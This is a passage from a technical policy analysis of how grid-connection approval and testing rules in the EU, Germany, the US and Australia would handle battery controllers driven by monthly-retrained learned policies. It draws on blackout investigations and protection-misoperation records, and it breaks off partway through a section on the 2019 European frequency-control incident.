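The false signal works well on a conventional controller because the controller's response depends on frequency and a few settings. The battery with a single policy might have 50 inputs, including prices, stored energy, local voltage and the time of day. A test on a quiet Tuesday morning shows how the policy reacts to a frequency drop at that morning's prices, but not whether it would release the same 4 MW at 6 p.m. in January, when training has taught it to save energy for the price peak.

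Owners use simulation to show how a plant responds to a severe fault, because a physical test would mean short-circuiting a transmission line. If the operator asks, the owner of a type C or D plant must supply a model that covers power control, voltage control, protection and the converters, along with block diagrams of the model's structure. The owner must also check the model against the results of the physical tests.

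An engineer's model of a gas turbine is an approximation, but a frozen learned policy is already software, so its owner can give the operator an exact copy. The owner might be reluctant, because the copy would include the battery's bidding strategy. The operator would learn very little from a block diagram of the neural network, and the copy would be out of date within a month.

### Approval in stages

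A type D plant needs three notifications. The first lets the owner energise the site's internal network, once the owner and the network company have agreed on the protection and control settings. The second lets the plant generate provisionally, for up to 24 months, while the owner carries out the tests. To get it, the owner can expect to submit technical data, simulation models, studies of expected performance and a test plan. The network company issues the final notification when the owner has resolved every incompatibility and updated the models with measured values. Type B and C plants need only a final notification, based on one set of documents.

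This sequence assumes that the plant stays the same throughout. If an owner who retrains a controller every month ran the tests in March and received the final notification in June, the approval would be based on measurements of a policy that the owner had since replaced three times.

An owner can also submit an equipment certificate instead of carrying out a test. A certificate for the battery's inverters would stay accurate after the policy is retrained, because it shows how the inverters respond to commands, not which commands the policy sends.

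The code has a procedure for type D plants that fall out of compliance after approval. The owner must tell the network company at once about a significant modification or a loss of capability, and must apply for a limited notification if the problem is likely to last more than three months. An owner who expected next month's version of the controller to correct a bad response would not have to apply.

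### What counts as a change in the EU

The *General guidance on compliance verification* (2021) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes how new or significantly modernised equipment should undergo site tests and simulations, then monitoring for the rest of its life.

The European Commission's code requires the owner to give notice of any planned modification of a plant's "technical capabilities" that may affect compliance. It also allows the network company to order new tests under a regular repeat plan, or after "any failure, modification or replacement of any equipment" that may affect compliance.

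An owner could argue that retraining meets neither trigger. The battery's inverters are unchanged and can still supply 50 MW or 46 megavars. Retraining changes how the battery uses its capabilities, whereas the code mostly specifies what a plant must be capable of. The network company could reply that a droop response exists only if the software delivers it, and that "may affect" is easily met. I think the network company's reading is better for a policy that computes the response itself, but the word "equipment" gives the owner a respectable argument.

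A separate clause on control settings is harder to avoid. The owner of a plant of type B or above must agree with the network company and the transmission operator on the settings of any control device needed for transmission system stability, and on any later changes to them. If the parameters of a neural network are settings, every monthly update requires both to agree. The owner would say that the setting is 5% droop and that it has not changed. But the code also requires type C plants to be able to report their actual droop and deadband to the control centre in real time, and an end-to-end neural network need not contain either number. The owner would have to estimate them from the policy's behaviour, which would again require a test.

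Under the repeat plan, a network company could demand tests every month without proving that anything had changed. It therefore has enough authority to test, but it may get no warning that a new control policy is coming.

The code excludes all storage except pumped hydro, so for now none of this binds the battery, and national rules apply instead. Portugal, for instance, now requires large batteries to be grid-forming, meaning their inverters maintain their own voltage instead of following the grid's, according to Murray (2026), in *Portugal makes grid-forming mandatory for large-scale BESS and launches 1GW tender*.

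### The draft replacement

ACER (2023), the agency for cooperation between the EU's energy regulators, recommended a revision in December 2023 that would bring batteries into the code. The Commission then put the work aside for lack of resources, according to minutes of the Grid Connection European Stakeholder Committee. It consulted on a draft from 8 July to 25 August 2026 (VDE FNN, *Reinstate established deadlines for the national implementation of the NC RfG 2.0*, 2026). The Commission can adopt the new code without a vote by member states, but it appears not to have done so by early December. Most of the requirements would apply only to plants that connect at least two years after the code enters into force, so they are unlikely to take effect before 2029.

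The draft, the European Commission's *network code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026), treats a battery as a generator and applies the requirements to charging as well as discharging. It also introduces a test for "significant modernisation", which each national regulator would define from a set of criteria:

- an increase in maximum capacity above a threshold of 5% to 20%
- an increase in reactive power capability above a threshold of 10% to 20%
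- a change in the plant's capabilities for frequency stability and active power management
- for types C and D, a change of components other than through maintenance.

Retraining could meet the third criterion if it altered the droop response. It might also meet the fourth, since the draft counts any "active element" whose response may affect compliance as a component, although an owner would probably describe a monthly update as maintenance. But after a significant modernisation, the whole plant has to meet the new code, including the parts that nobody changed. A regulator would hardly want to trigger that every month and would probably define "significant modernisation" to exclude retraining. The battery would then still be subject to the duties to give notice and repeat tests, which the draft leaves nearly unchanged.

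The draft's rules on certificates are more promising. They would allow certificates for single components as well as for whole generating units, and network companies would have to accept those issued by accredited certifiers in other member states. The draft also defines a component "family" as a group of products from one manufacturer that perform equivalently to a representative product that has passed the tests. Twelve monthly versions of a policy could in principle form a family, but someone would have to show that they were equivalent. The draft lets each country set the limits of a family, so a country could state which tests a new version must pass to stay in the family.

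### Germany, the United States and Australia

German rules already cover batteries and split approval into a unit certificate and a plant certificate. For the unit certificate, an accredited body tests one type of inverter and validates a simulation model of it. For the plant certificate, a certifier uses these simulation models to calculate whether the whole site, including its cables, transformers and plant controller, will meet the rules. The plant controller also needs its own component certificate.

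Certifiers work under the international standard ISO/IEC 17065, which requires a certificate holder to report without delay any change that may affect conformity. The certifier then decides what to test again. A new policy in the plant controller clearly could affect conformity, so monthly retraining should lead to twelve reports a year. Of the regimes compared here, this comes closest to having an independent engineer look at each version, though it depends on the supplier sending the reports.

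In the United States, standard 1547 from the engineers' association IEEE (2018) sets the requirements for equipment on local distribution networks. A 50 MW battery would more often connect to the transmission grid under an individual agreement, but the standard is useful for its treatment of software. IEEE says the companion standard, 1547.1, covers tests of the product type, of units in production, at commissioning and periodically afterwards. Inverters listed under the safety standard UL 1741 have to pass the 1547.1 tests, according to Energy-Storage.News' *The long-awaited IEEE standard that paves the way for more energy storage*. These requirements are voluntary until state regulators adopt them, as NREL's *Highlights of IEEE Standard 1547-2018* points out.

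Standard 1547 includes functional changes to software or firmware among the events after which equipment may need to be verified again. Some utilities go further and require a test whenever the owner changes the software at the interface with the grid. Retraining a neural network can change its function even if the program stays the same, because the function depends on the numbers set by training. A supplier would therefore have a weak argument that retraining doesn't count as a software change.

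The type test is done in a laboratory on a single inverter, without a plant-level policy, so an inverter keeps its certificate even if the policy that sends it commands changes every month. Sandia, a US national laboratory, warns in a slide deck that lab tests do not fully verify many of the 2018 requirements, which makes site evaluation and commissioning more important. Even an unchanged inverter can lose its certificate, because Intertek, a certification company, withdraws reports that have not been updated to the latest edition of UL 1741.

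Australia has the strictest trigger. For each technical requirement, the owner negotiates a performance standard with the network company and AEMO, set between a minimum and a level that guarantees acceptance. The owner then needs written approval before changing the control settings those standards depend on. An alteration that affects performance against a standard also reopens negotiation of that standard. If a policy's parameters count as settings, the battery's owner would need approval before every monthly release, from organisations used to settings that stay the same for years. Many owners would probably stop retraining the part that controls voltage, though that may not matter much.

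The rules use different terms to define which changes require a new test. The EU code refers to capabilities and equipment, the German rules to conformity, the American standard to software, and the Australian rules to settings. None of them mentions learned parameters, so whether a change to those parameters requires a new test depends on how an engineer or a lawyer interprets a term chosen for another purpose.

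### Whether a passed test covers the points between

One response is that the rules can be technology-neutral, because the tests measure current and voltage at the connection point and the controller affects the grid only through these. Network companies seldom see the source code of conventional controllers either, and the EU draft allows encrypted simulation models. The owner must keep the plant compliant throughout its life, so an update that spoils the droop response is a breach even if nobody has ordered a test.

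Operators can also look for problems during normal operation, because grid frequency varies all day and each excursion beyond the deadband is a small test of how a plant responds. The EU draft would add a limit on oscillations caused by a plant's own controls. At the default values, a 50 MW battery would not be allowed to keep swinging its output by more than 500 kW either way, whatever software was responsible.

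The opposing answer is the argument behind the AI Act, that a neural network can pass at two tested points and fail in between. Droop shows how large the error could be. Two measurements fix the straight line of a conventional droop controller, but with a neural network their value depends on how steeply its output can change. Say that a policy gives the correct response at the edge of the deadband (0 MW) and 0.2 Hz beyond it (4 MW). If its output can change by at most L megawatts per hertz, the furthest it can stray from the droop line between those points is

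0.2 × (L² − 20²) / (2L) MW,

where 20 is the slope of the line in megawatts per hertz. With L = 25, the largest possible error is 0.9 MW. With L = 100, it is 9.6 MW, more than twice the response that the tester measured at 0.2 Hz. Both policies pass both tests, and retraining could turn the first into the second without moving either measured point.

If ten inputs matter rather than one, and the tester tries five values of each, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or about 9.8 million. Testing them all on site at ten minutes each would take 186 years. A simulator runs these tests far faster, but the approval is then only as reliable as the simulator, and approved plants have behaved differently from their models in real disturbances.

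Conventional controllers also have points where a limit or a change of mode abruptly changes their response, and site tests can miss them. But an engineer can find these points in the design documents, and they stay the same from year to year.

Which answer is right depends on what the policy controls. If it only picks targets, such as how fast to charge or what voltage to aim for, and fixed code handles the response to disturbances, retraining leaves most of what the tests measured unchanged. The existing EU code tends to favour this arrangement, because it requires the response to high frequency to override every other instruction on active power. For the battery with a single policy, the second answer is much stronger, because the neural network computes the response itself.

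Only some of the tests would need repeating after each monthly retraining. The reactive power test takes at least four hours and mainly checks the inverters, which retraining doesn't change. The frequency and voltage steps test the software, and the owner could run them before each release on a spare controller connected to a simulated grid, varying prices and stored energy as well. For the network company to see the results, the rules would need to list any change to the software that computes the response as a trigger. Approval under the AI Act would not be a substitute, because the Act does not count retraining that the provider planned in advance as a substantial modification, even though it can change the droop.

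## Blackouts in which approved equipment behaved differently from its models

Connection approvals rely on simulation to assess how plants will respond to severe faults. Official investigations of four blackouts since 2016 describe real faults in which plants did not respond as the system operator expected.

None of these events involved reinforcement learning. Engineers had written the control logic, and it stayed the same from month to month. The events are still relevant to learning controllers because the owner of such a controller would submit the same kinds of models and test results, and the grid operator would use those models to decide how much power the grid can safely carry.

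### South Australia, September 2016

On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia, and the faults caused six voltage dips within two minutes. Wind turbines are supposed to ride through such dips, staying connected and helping the voltage recover. Each dip was within the turbines' capability, according to AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), and at first the turbines rode through them.

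But eight wind farms had a protection feature that counted the dips and cut output when the count passed a pre-set limit. Five of them had a limit of two dips in two minutes, and three had a limit of five. The Waterloo wind farm, with a limit of ten, kept running through all six dips. A ninth farm lost output because its turbines stopped supplying current during each dip and recovered slowly.

Together the nine farms shed 456 MW, a quarter of the state's demand, in under seven seconds. Imports from Victoria rose sharply to replace the lost power until protection disconnected the main interconnector, which removed about another 900 MW. Frequency then fell too fast for automatic load cuts to stop it, and about 850,000 customers lost power.

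AEMO had not known the counter existed, and it was missing from every model the affected farms had submitted. AEMO checked ride-through mainly by comparing a plant's recorded response to real faults with its simulated response, and nobody had reported a case in which repeated faults had reached the limit. A simulation of the storm with the approved models would have shown the farms staying connected.

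AEMO restricted the farms' output within days and lifted the restriction once the operators had raised the turbines' limits. The manufacturers had set these limits to protect the turbines from mechanical stress and overheating, but the operators found that they could raise the limits somewhat without damaging the turbines.

AGL, the energy company whose subsidiaries ran four of the farms, responded that they had performed in line with their design, performance standards and licences. It had a point about the performance standards, since AEMO itself noted that the national rules contained no specific minimum that would have prevented the loss of output. The Australian Energy Regulator, or AER, instead took operators to court for using ride-through settings without written approval. The Federal Court of Australia (2020) declared that the Snowtown 2 wind farm had done so for three years, and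 by 2022 four operators had received penalties totalling A$6.15 million. Meanwhile, AEMC's *Generator technical performance standards* (2018) changed the national rules to require new plants to ride through repeated disturbances.

Australia's requirement for written approval of settings is the strictest of those compared in the previous section, and it was already in force when these farms connected. It did not help, because AEMO did not know the setting existed and so could not ask about it.

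### Great Britain, August 2019

On the afternoon of 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Protection cleared the fault in under a tenth of a second, but output at Hornsea 1, a large offshore wind farm, dropped from 799 MW to 62 MW. Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) found that the onshore control system had worked as expected, but that the offshore turbine controllers had reacted incorrectly to voltage fluctuations and the two sets of controls had become unstable together.

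Ørsted, the wind farm's operator, gave a fuller account in a report that National Grid ESO, then Britain's system operator, published with its own. The wind farm swung between supplying and absorbing reactive power until it was absorbing about 560 megavars. That pulled the voltage on its collection cables down from 34 kilovolts to 20. For a given power, current is inversely proportional to voltage, so a turbine trying to maintain full output would have needed

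34 / 20 = 1.7 times

its normal current. Overcurrent protection shut down two of the wind farm's three sections in 107 milliseconds.

The Little Barford gas-fired power station lost 244 MW at almost the same moment. Small local generators also disconnected, including 350 to 430 MW whose protection was set to react to a rapid change in frequency. The total loss reached about 1,500 MW, when reserves could cover only 1,000 MW, and later rose to at least 1,990 MW. Automatic load cuts disconnected 1.15 million customers, and network companies restored supply within 45 minutes.

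Ørsted wrote that it had modelled and physically tested each stage of the wind farm in line with the grid code, but Hornsea had only an interim approval. National Grid ESO's test record shows that the completed voltage tests had covered the reactive power equipment at 20% of capacity. The voltage test at full capacity and the check of the models against test results had not yet been done. One section of the wind farm had a frequency test on the day of the blackout. Ofgem criticised the system operator for relying heavily on Ørsted's self-certification of such a complex connection.

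Simulations by Ørsted and its manufacturer had already suggested that the wind farm would have voltage control problems at its full planned output of 1,200 MW, though not at 800 MW. The simulated problems were not severe enough to shut it down, and Ørsted had not discussed these results with the system operator. There was another warning ten minutes before the lightning strike, when a 2% step in voltage set off an oscillation that died away.

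The manufacturer had already proposed a software update, and Ørsted installed it the next day, three days ahead of schedule. It is an advantage that software can be corrected quickly, but Ofgem was concerned that the system operator had let the wind farm reconnect before anyone had finished analysing the root cause. The owner of a learning controller could likewise retrain it overnight after a failure, and would be under the same financial pressure to reconnect.

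A different software update made the disruption worse. When frequency fell below 49 hertz, about 60 commuter trains shut down, and some locked themselves out, which the manufacturer had not intended. Drivers could restart the trains that ran an older version of the control software. The newer version had removed that option, with no visible effect on daily service, so a technician with a laptop had to visit each of about 30 trains.

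The operators of Hornsea and Little Barford each agreed to pay £4.5 million into a redress fund. Ofgem told the system operator to review how it tests and models new and modified plants, especially complex ones. Ofgem also found that providers of frequency response had delivered 14% to 17% less than they should have.

### Brazil, August 2023

On 15 August 2023, a 500-kilovolt line in the north-eastern Brazilian state of Ceará disconnected. A transmission grid should survive the loss of one line, but voltage dropped sharply, and the failure spread to 25 states and the federal district. More than a third of Brazilians lost power, according to Canal Solar's *ONS divulga versão final do RAP e conclui análise sobre o apagão*. The first public estimate of lost demand was 16,000 MW, and later figures were higher.

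The national system operator, ONS, identified voltage control at wind and solar plants as the main cause. Its report, which the federal audit court quotes in TCU (2026), states that the plants provided far less dynamic reactive support than their owners' mathematical models had predicted. ONS had used those models in the studies that set the grid's operating limits.

A made-up example shows how such an error can defeat a careful operator. Suppose the studies count on 600 megavars of support after a line trips, and the plants deliver 200. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the battery, the missing 400 megavars lower the voltage by a further

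ΔV/V ≈ 400 / 5,000 = 8%

on a part of the grid with a short-circuit power of 5,000 megavolt-amperes. That may be enough to make other equipment disconnect, although the study had found the situation safe.

ONS first tried to simulate the blackout with the data that owners had supplied when their plants entered service. None of these simulations reproduced the voltage drop, ONS wrote in a passage quoted by Brasil de Fato. It succeeded only with data that owners sent after the blackout. Owners therefore either already had better data or could produce it within weeks, but nothing had prompted them to supply it earlier. Mercado e Consumo reported that a draft of the ONS report called for "hundreds" of corrective measures to be completed by July 2024, including validation of generators' models.

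### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. A 49-member expert panel, whose final report ENTSO-E (2026) published in March, blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, rapid reductions in output, and generators that disconnected. Voltage rose too high, whereas in Brazil it had fallen. Early estimates put the generation lost in the first 20 seconds at about 2,200 MW, after which the rest of the system collapsed.

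Many smaller renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, which ties their reactive power to their active power whatever the voltage is doing. At a power factor of 0.98, the relationship is

Q = P × tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 0.2 × P.

At this ratio, a group of plants producing 500 MW absorbs about 100 megavars of reactive power, which holds the voltage down. If the group halves its output, it absorbs only about 50 megavars, and the voltage rises. If the high voltage then makes the plants disconnect, they absorb nothing, and the voltage rises further. The plants would be following their instructions throughout.

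Some equipment also disconnected too early. Particle.news' *ENTSO‑E Final Report on Iberian Blackout Issues 22 Fixes* describes about 335 MW tripping near Granada at a voltage below the legal threshold. Rooftop solar units also disconnected when their inverters' protection activated.

Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said that voltage control, not renewables, was the problem, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Red Eléctrica, the Spanish system operator, denied any wrongdoing. The Spanish regulator had already approved a new procedure in June 2025 that lets renewable plants actively control voltage. The panel recommended the same voltage limits across Europe, which would lower Spain's ceiling from 435 kilovolts to 420. Its recommendations are not binding until regulators or governments adopt them.

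### Repeated trips in the United States and Order 901

American grids have had many smaller versions of the same failure. In August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused faults on transmission lines, and solar plants lost nearly 1,200 MW. NERC found that about 700 MW of this was lost because the faults briefly distorted the voltage waveform, and the inverters' software calculated a frequency far below the true one and disconnected them. A laboratory test with a clean signal would not have revealed this error. Near Odessa, Texas, faults led to the loss of about 1,100 MW of solar output in May 2021 and about 1,700 MW from inverter-based resources in June 2022.

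By 2023, NERC had published a dozen reports on such disturbances. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) summarises their common finding that some inverter-based resources are not set up to support the grid during a disturbance, so they cut their output, briefly stop supplying current, or disconnect. The standard in force at the time mainly governed protection settings, and a plant could meet it without continuing to supply power through a fault.

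FERC's *Reliability Standards To Address Inverter-Based Resources* (2023), usually called Order 901, told NERC to write standards on data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and performance, with a final deadline of 4 November 2026. Texas RE's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (2026) reports that FERC had approved three standards by July 2025. These require recording equipment at plants, set ride-through requirements, and make owners investigate unexpected changes in output. FERC approved the standards on data and models in February 2026, when NERC was still working on those for planning and operational studies.

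The February package separates two tasks that engineers often confuse:

- In model verification, someone checks the model's structure and parameters against documents on the equipment's design and settings.
- In model validation, someone compares the model's results with measurements.

If the settings documents listed the South Australian counter, verification could have exposed it. Validation could have exposed the weak voltage support in Brazil. For a learned policy, verification is almost trivial, because an engineer can check that the simulator and the plant run identical files. But the engineer can't tell from the network's parameters how the plant will respond, so nearly all the evidence about behaviour has to come from validation.

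Planning organisations must now compare their models of the grid with its actual behaviour at least every 24 months. The battery with a single policy would run 24 policies in that time. The new standards would cover the battery's owner if it connects at 60 kilovolts or more, since its 55 megavolt-ampere capacity is large enough.

The package also requires owners of inverter-based resources to supply electromagnetic transient models, which simulate the waveform within each cycle and can show the kind of misreading that happened in California. Six system operators objected to an exemption for older plants whose manufacturers no longer support such models, because it would leave planners without models of those plants. FERC kept the exemption, accepting NERC's argument that owners could build such a model themselves only by stressing the plant in ways that might endanger the grid.

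### Which failures a learning controller would worsen

Most of these events had several causes, and different remedies apply to each.

| Event | Wrong or incomplete model | Wrong setting or control fault | Rule that did not require the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australia | Dip counter missing | Limits of two and five dips | No minimum for repeated dips |
| Great Britain | Instability not foreseen at 800 MW | Turbine controllers; sensitive protection on small generators | Not for Hornsea, which broke existing rules |
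| Brazil | Voltage support overstated | Weak voltage control in the field | Not a main finding |
| Spain and Portugal | Not a main finding | Disconnections below the legal threshold | Fixed power factor; higher voltage ceiling than elsewhere |
| US disturbances | Models that did not show the trips | Misread frequency; momentary loss of current | Older standard focused on protection settings |

A learning controller would make wrong models more dangerous, because it trains on them. The impedance errors that Shi and colleagues tested did little harm to voltage control, but the models in South Australia and Brazil left out or badly overstated some of the equipment's behaviour. A policy trained on the Brazilian models would have learned to rely on voltage support that did not exist.

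Training also tends to favor actions that look good because of errors in the simulator. Suppose 100 possible actions are equally safe, and the simulator's estimate of the voltage margin for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The action that looks safest will on average look 5 points safer than it is. An engineer who compared only three actions would overestimate the best by about 1.7 points. The overestimate grows with the number of options compared, and training compares more of them than an engineer would. Varying the simulator's parameters during training reduces this effect, but only for errors in the parameters that the designer thought to vary.

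Learned controllers could reduce one source of modelling error. The models in South Australia left out part of the control logic, but an exact copy of a frozen policy would include it. The inverters, cables and grid around the policy would still need models, which would have their own errors.

Learning controllers would make wrong settings harder to find and correct. The South Australian limit was a number that an operator could look up, a court could ask about, and an engineer could raise without changing anything else. A neural network with a memory of recent events could learn to cut output after several voltage dips, perhaps because its reward penalised wear on the equipment. No single parameter would contain the limit, and a tester would discover it only by simulating several dips in a row. To remove it, the owner would have to retrain the network, which could change its other responses.

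A policy that learns in service might compensate for some settings and wiring mistakes. At one South Australian wind farm, AEMO traced an unexpected reactive response to current sensors with reversed polarity. A controller that learned from the results of its actions might have adapted to the reversed signal. But adapting would also have hidden the mistake, and if a technician had later fixed the wiring, the controller would have responded the wrong way. Protection built into the equipment, such as a turbine's dip counter or an inverter's overcurrent limit, will act regardless of which policy sends the commands.

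A revenue-maximising policy would do the most predictable harm where the rules have gaps. As with the battery's everyday choice between sales and voltage support, it would have no reason to help during repeated voltage dips unless a rule or payment covered them. In Spain, active voltage control would probably have helped, and either a learning controller or a conventional one could have supplied it. The remedy in both cases is to require the behaviour or pay for it, and a requirement specific to AI would add little.

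### Whether better models and monitoring are enough

An engineer could accept all of this and still see no need for AI rules, because ordinary measures corrected the faults, including higher dip limits, a software update, new model data and stricter ride-through standards. Recorders at the connection point show a mismatch between a plant and its model whatever the cause, and the standards that followed Order 901 apply regardless of the software a plant runs.

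This is mostly right as a matter of law, but monitoring depends on time and repetition. Suppose a fault severe enough to test the battery's response occurs four times a year. The chance that at least one occurs during the month in which a given policy is in service is

1 − e^(−4/12) ≈ 0.28.

Nearly three-quarters of the monthly policies would leave service without facing such a fault. A conventional controller would face about 80 in 20 years, and each would add to the evidence about that same controller. Even a long record can miss a rare sequence of events, as AEMO's did, and the grid may lack the instruments needed to record one. Digital Substation reports that investigators could not fully reconstruct the oscillations before the Spanish blackout because high-speed measurements were sparse.

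Regulators could fix much of this by requiring owners to supply an updated model whenever the software that computes a plant's response changes, the same trigger suggested for connection tests. Owners could not use measurements of the old software to validate the new model. The rule would rarely affect owners of conventional controllers, but those who retrain monthly would have to comply each time.

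The owner of a learning controller could partly test each new policy by replay before releasing it. The owner would store the voltages and frequencies from past disturbances, feed them to the policy, and compare its commands with what the grid needed. A library of 80 recorded faults would expose a new policy in an afternoon to as many faults as it would otherwise meet in 20 years. However, recorded voltages do not react to the policy's commands. That matters little for a small battery on a strong part of the grid, but at Hornsea the trouble came from the wind farm's effect on its own voltage. To catch that kind of instability, the owner would have to validate a model of the grid and then test the policy on a simulation that responds to its commands.

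## Protection misoperations and automatic control failures

Protection relays have opened circuit breakers without human approval for more than a century, and grid companies study relay mistakes more closely than those of any other automatic device. Relay logic is far simpler than a learned policy, but the record of these devices is the best available guide to how reliable an automatic device has to be and how its owners can learn from its errors.

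### Two ways a relay can fail

A relay can fail to trip during a fault, or trip when it should not. If it fails to trip, the fault persists until backup relays disconnect a larger part of the grid. An unnecessary trip disconnects a healthy line or plant, but the grid can usually survive this because operators plan for the loss of any single element. WECC, the reliability body for western North America, therefore considers failures to trip worse.

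Engineers can rarely reduce the risk of a needless trip without increasing the risk of a missed fault, or the reverse. For example, suppose a line carries up to 1,000 amperes in normal service and has a relay that trips on high current. If the relay is set at 1,100 amperes, it will detect nearly every fault but may also trip during a harmless surge. Raising the setting to 1,400 amperes will prevent that trip, but the relay may then miss a weak fault.

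Adding relays also changes the balance between missed faults and unnecessary trips. In the table below, each relay independently misses 1% of faults and trips during 2% of the disturbances it should ignore.

| Arrangement | Faults missed | Unnecessary trips |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 2% |
| Two relays, either can trip the line | 0.01% | about 4% |
| Two relays, both must agree | about 2% | 0.04% |
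| Three relays, any two must agree | about 0.03% | about 0.12% |

Important transmission lines commonly have two relay systems, either of which can trip the line. This makes a missed fault very unlikely but unnecessary trips more common.

### The duty to review every operation

NERC counts late trips as misoperations, along with missed and unnecessary ones. According to the definitions that Texas RE reproduces, a trip in non-fault conditions is too slow if the delay caused the protection of at least one other element to operate. A trip that staff cause during on-site maintenance or testing does not count as a misoperation.

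When a protection system opens a circuit breaker, the breaker's owner has 120 days under NERC's *PRC-004-6* to determine whether its own equipment misoperated. If it did, the owner must investigate at least once every two full quarters until it finds the cause or declares that it can't. It then has 60 days either to write a plan to correct the problem and assess whether its other protection systems need the same correction, or to explain why no correction would help. The duty applies to transmission owners, generator owners and some distributors (Giffin, 2024, *Protection System Standards*).

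The standard sets no maximum error rate. In 2024, companies reported 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations, or 5.6%, according to NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025). The rate was 6.4% in 2020. Incorrect settings and relay failures were the most common causes. In the western region, WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) attributes 41% of misoperations to incorrect settings and 14% to relay failures or malfunctions.

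ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) gives the formula for these rates, which divides misoperations by all protection operations. The formula leaves out the times when a relay correctly does nothing, so a rate of 5.6% does not mean that relays make the wrong decision 5.6% of the time. It also means the rate can rise because the grid had fewer faults. In the north-east, the rate rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024. Misoperations there increased by about a third, but operations also fell by 11%, which NERC thinks may reflect better weather, tree trimming and investment.

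Misoperations still matter because they turn small events into large ones. They played a part in 34 of the 60 transmission events that NERC analysed for 2024. In July, NERC (2026) described plans for an annual in-depth report on misoperations for protection engineers, with the first edition due by the end of the year.

For the battery with a single policy, PRC-004 would cover the relays but not the policy, because the standard excludes control functions. Under the standard, the owner would have to investigate if a relay disconnected the battery without cause, but not if the policy absorbed reactive power at the wrong moment. However, the newer rules on inverter-based resources require an investigation if output changes unexpectedly. With monthly retraining, the owner would replace the policy about four times within 120 days, so any investigation would need a saved copy of the version in use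 at the time.

### Approval of automatic schemes

Some automatic schemes take larger actions than a relay does. If a major line trips, a remedial action scheme might disconnect a power station within a fraction of a second to keep the remaining lines from overloading. NERC defines remedial action schemes as those that detect predetermined conditions and automatically take corrective action, such as tripping or adjusting generation, disconnecting customers or reconfiguring the grid.

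NERC's standard PRC-012 requires approval before such a scheme enters service. The owner sends the design to the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees a wide region of the grid. The coordinator has four months to review it, unless the two agree on another schedule, and the owner must resolve every reliability problem that the coordinator finds. Other duties continue for as long as the scheme is in use:

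- Planners reassess the scheme at least every five years, including what would happen if it operated by mistake.
- The owner analyses each operation, and each failure to operate, normally within 120 days. It checks whether the right conditions triggered the scheme, whether the scheme responded as designed, and whether the response helped.
- The owner tests most schemes at least every six years.

A functional change requires a new review. Under the standard, functional changes include any change to the scheme's logic beyond correcting existing errors, so retraining would count. If each review took the full four months, an owner could put three new policies into service a year instead of twelve.

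This is the clearest American rule on when changed logic needs new approval, but it would cover few learning controllers. NERC excludes ordinary generator controls, such as voltage regulators and automatic generation control, so it would probably exclude the battery's voltage control too. An owner might also argue that a policy that learns when to trip a plant does not respond to "predetermined" conditions. A regulator should reject that argument, because it would exempt the schemes whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

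### Chile, February 2025

On 25 February 2025, an unnecessary trip led to a blackout of Chile's entire national grid. *Estudio para análisis de falla EAF 089/2025* (2025) is the official analysis by the country's system operator, the Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional. The failure began on a 500-kilovolt line whose two circuits were carrying about 1,800 MW south from the north, which has much of the country's solar and wind power.

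Each circuit had two protection systems with differential relays. These compare the current entering a line with the current leaving it, because a difference means that current is escaping through a fault. The relays at the two ends need a communications link and synchronised readings to do this. From 1.35 p.m. the first protection system had no working link, and its differential function was inactive. The second system kept protecting the line over a backup link. The line's owner, Interchile, tried to restore the first link, and at 3.15 p.m., while the relays were resynchronising, the first system tripped both circuits, although neither had a fault.

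Operators had prepared the grid for the loss of one circuit, not both. Power surged onto the parallel 220-kilovolt lines, and their relays disconnected them within about a second and a half. This split the grid into a northern part with too much generation and a southern part with too little. The south collapsed about five seconds later. The north lasted about four minutes, until high voltage disconnected one plant after another. Customers had been using 11,066 MW, and all of them lost power.

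In *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*, Velar (2025) compared measurements with simulations for the Coordinador, where he is a manager. In the simulations, the southern part of the grid remained stable if all protection worked correctly. In the actual event, 1,450 MW of generation disconnected earlier than expected, and the automatic load cuts fell short. At several companies, these cuts disconnected local networks where small generators were producing more than customers consumed, which removed 83.5 MW of generation from a grid that was already short of it. In his slides, Velar attributes the northern collapse to low frequency rather than high voltage, so the Coordinador's accounts differ on that point.

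Interchile had not told the Coordinador that it was working on the link. With notice, the Coordinador could have taken precautions, such as reducing the flow on the line. The relays had been in service since 2018, and Interchile's installations had had no similar failure in the previous two years. That record was poor evidence about resynchronisation, which happens only after a link has failed. When the analysis came out three weeks later, Interchile was still trying to find out why the relays had tripped.

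In the United States, a similar trip might not be counted in the misoperation statistics if staff caused it during on-site maintenance. The same exemption would be a mistake for learning controllers, because it could exclude errors that appear while an owner is installing a new control policy.

The investigators also lacked the evidence to judge many other relay operations that day. Relays at several plants had incorrect time stamps, and one company sent recordings of an earlier event. Peña reports that Chile's electricity regulator has since brought charges against the Coordinador's board and eight companies.

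### Two controllers that acted correctly on bad data

A controller that works exactly as designed can still do harm if a measurement is wrong. This happened on two continents in the same week of January 2019.

In the early hours of 11 January, a steam turbine at a power plant in Florida began to push power in and out of the grid. Zhu (2022), drawing on NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019), traces the problem to a failed connection on a transformer used to measure voltage. The turbine had a control that closes steam valves when the electrical load suddenly drops, to keep the turbine from spinning too fast. The false voltage reading made the load appear to have dropped, so the control closed and reopened the valves about every four seconds.

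One cycle every four seconds, or 0.25 hertz, matched a natural frequency at which power plants across eastern North America swing against each other. Regular pushes at a natural frequency build up. In *EI Oscillation Event*, Fritch (2019) reports power swings that lasted nearly 18 minutes, at 200 MW around Florida and 50 MW as far away as New England. A test of the turbine alone could have shown the valves cycling but not the effect on the rest of the grid.

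In Europe, the trouble had started on 9 January at 1.25 p.m., when the measured flow on four lines between Germany and Austria froze at one value. The measurement fed a load-frequency controller, the European counterpart of automatic generation control, which calculates an error for its area:

error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + K × (actual frequency − 50 Hz)

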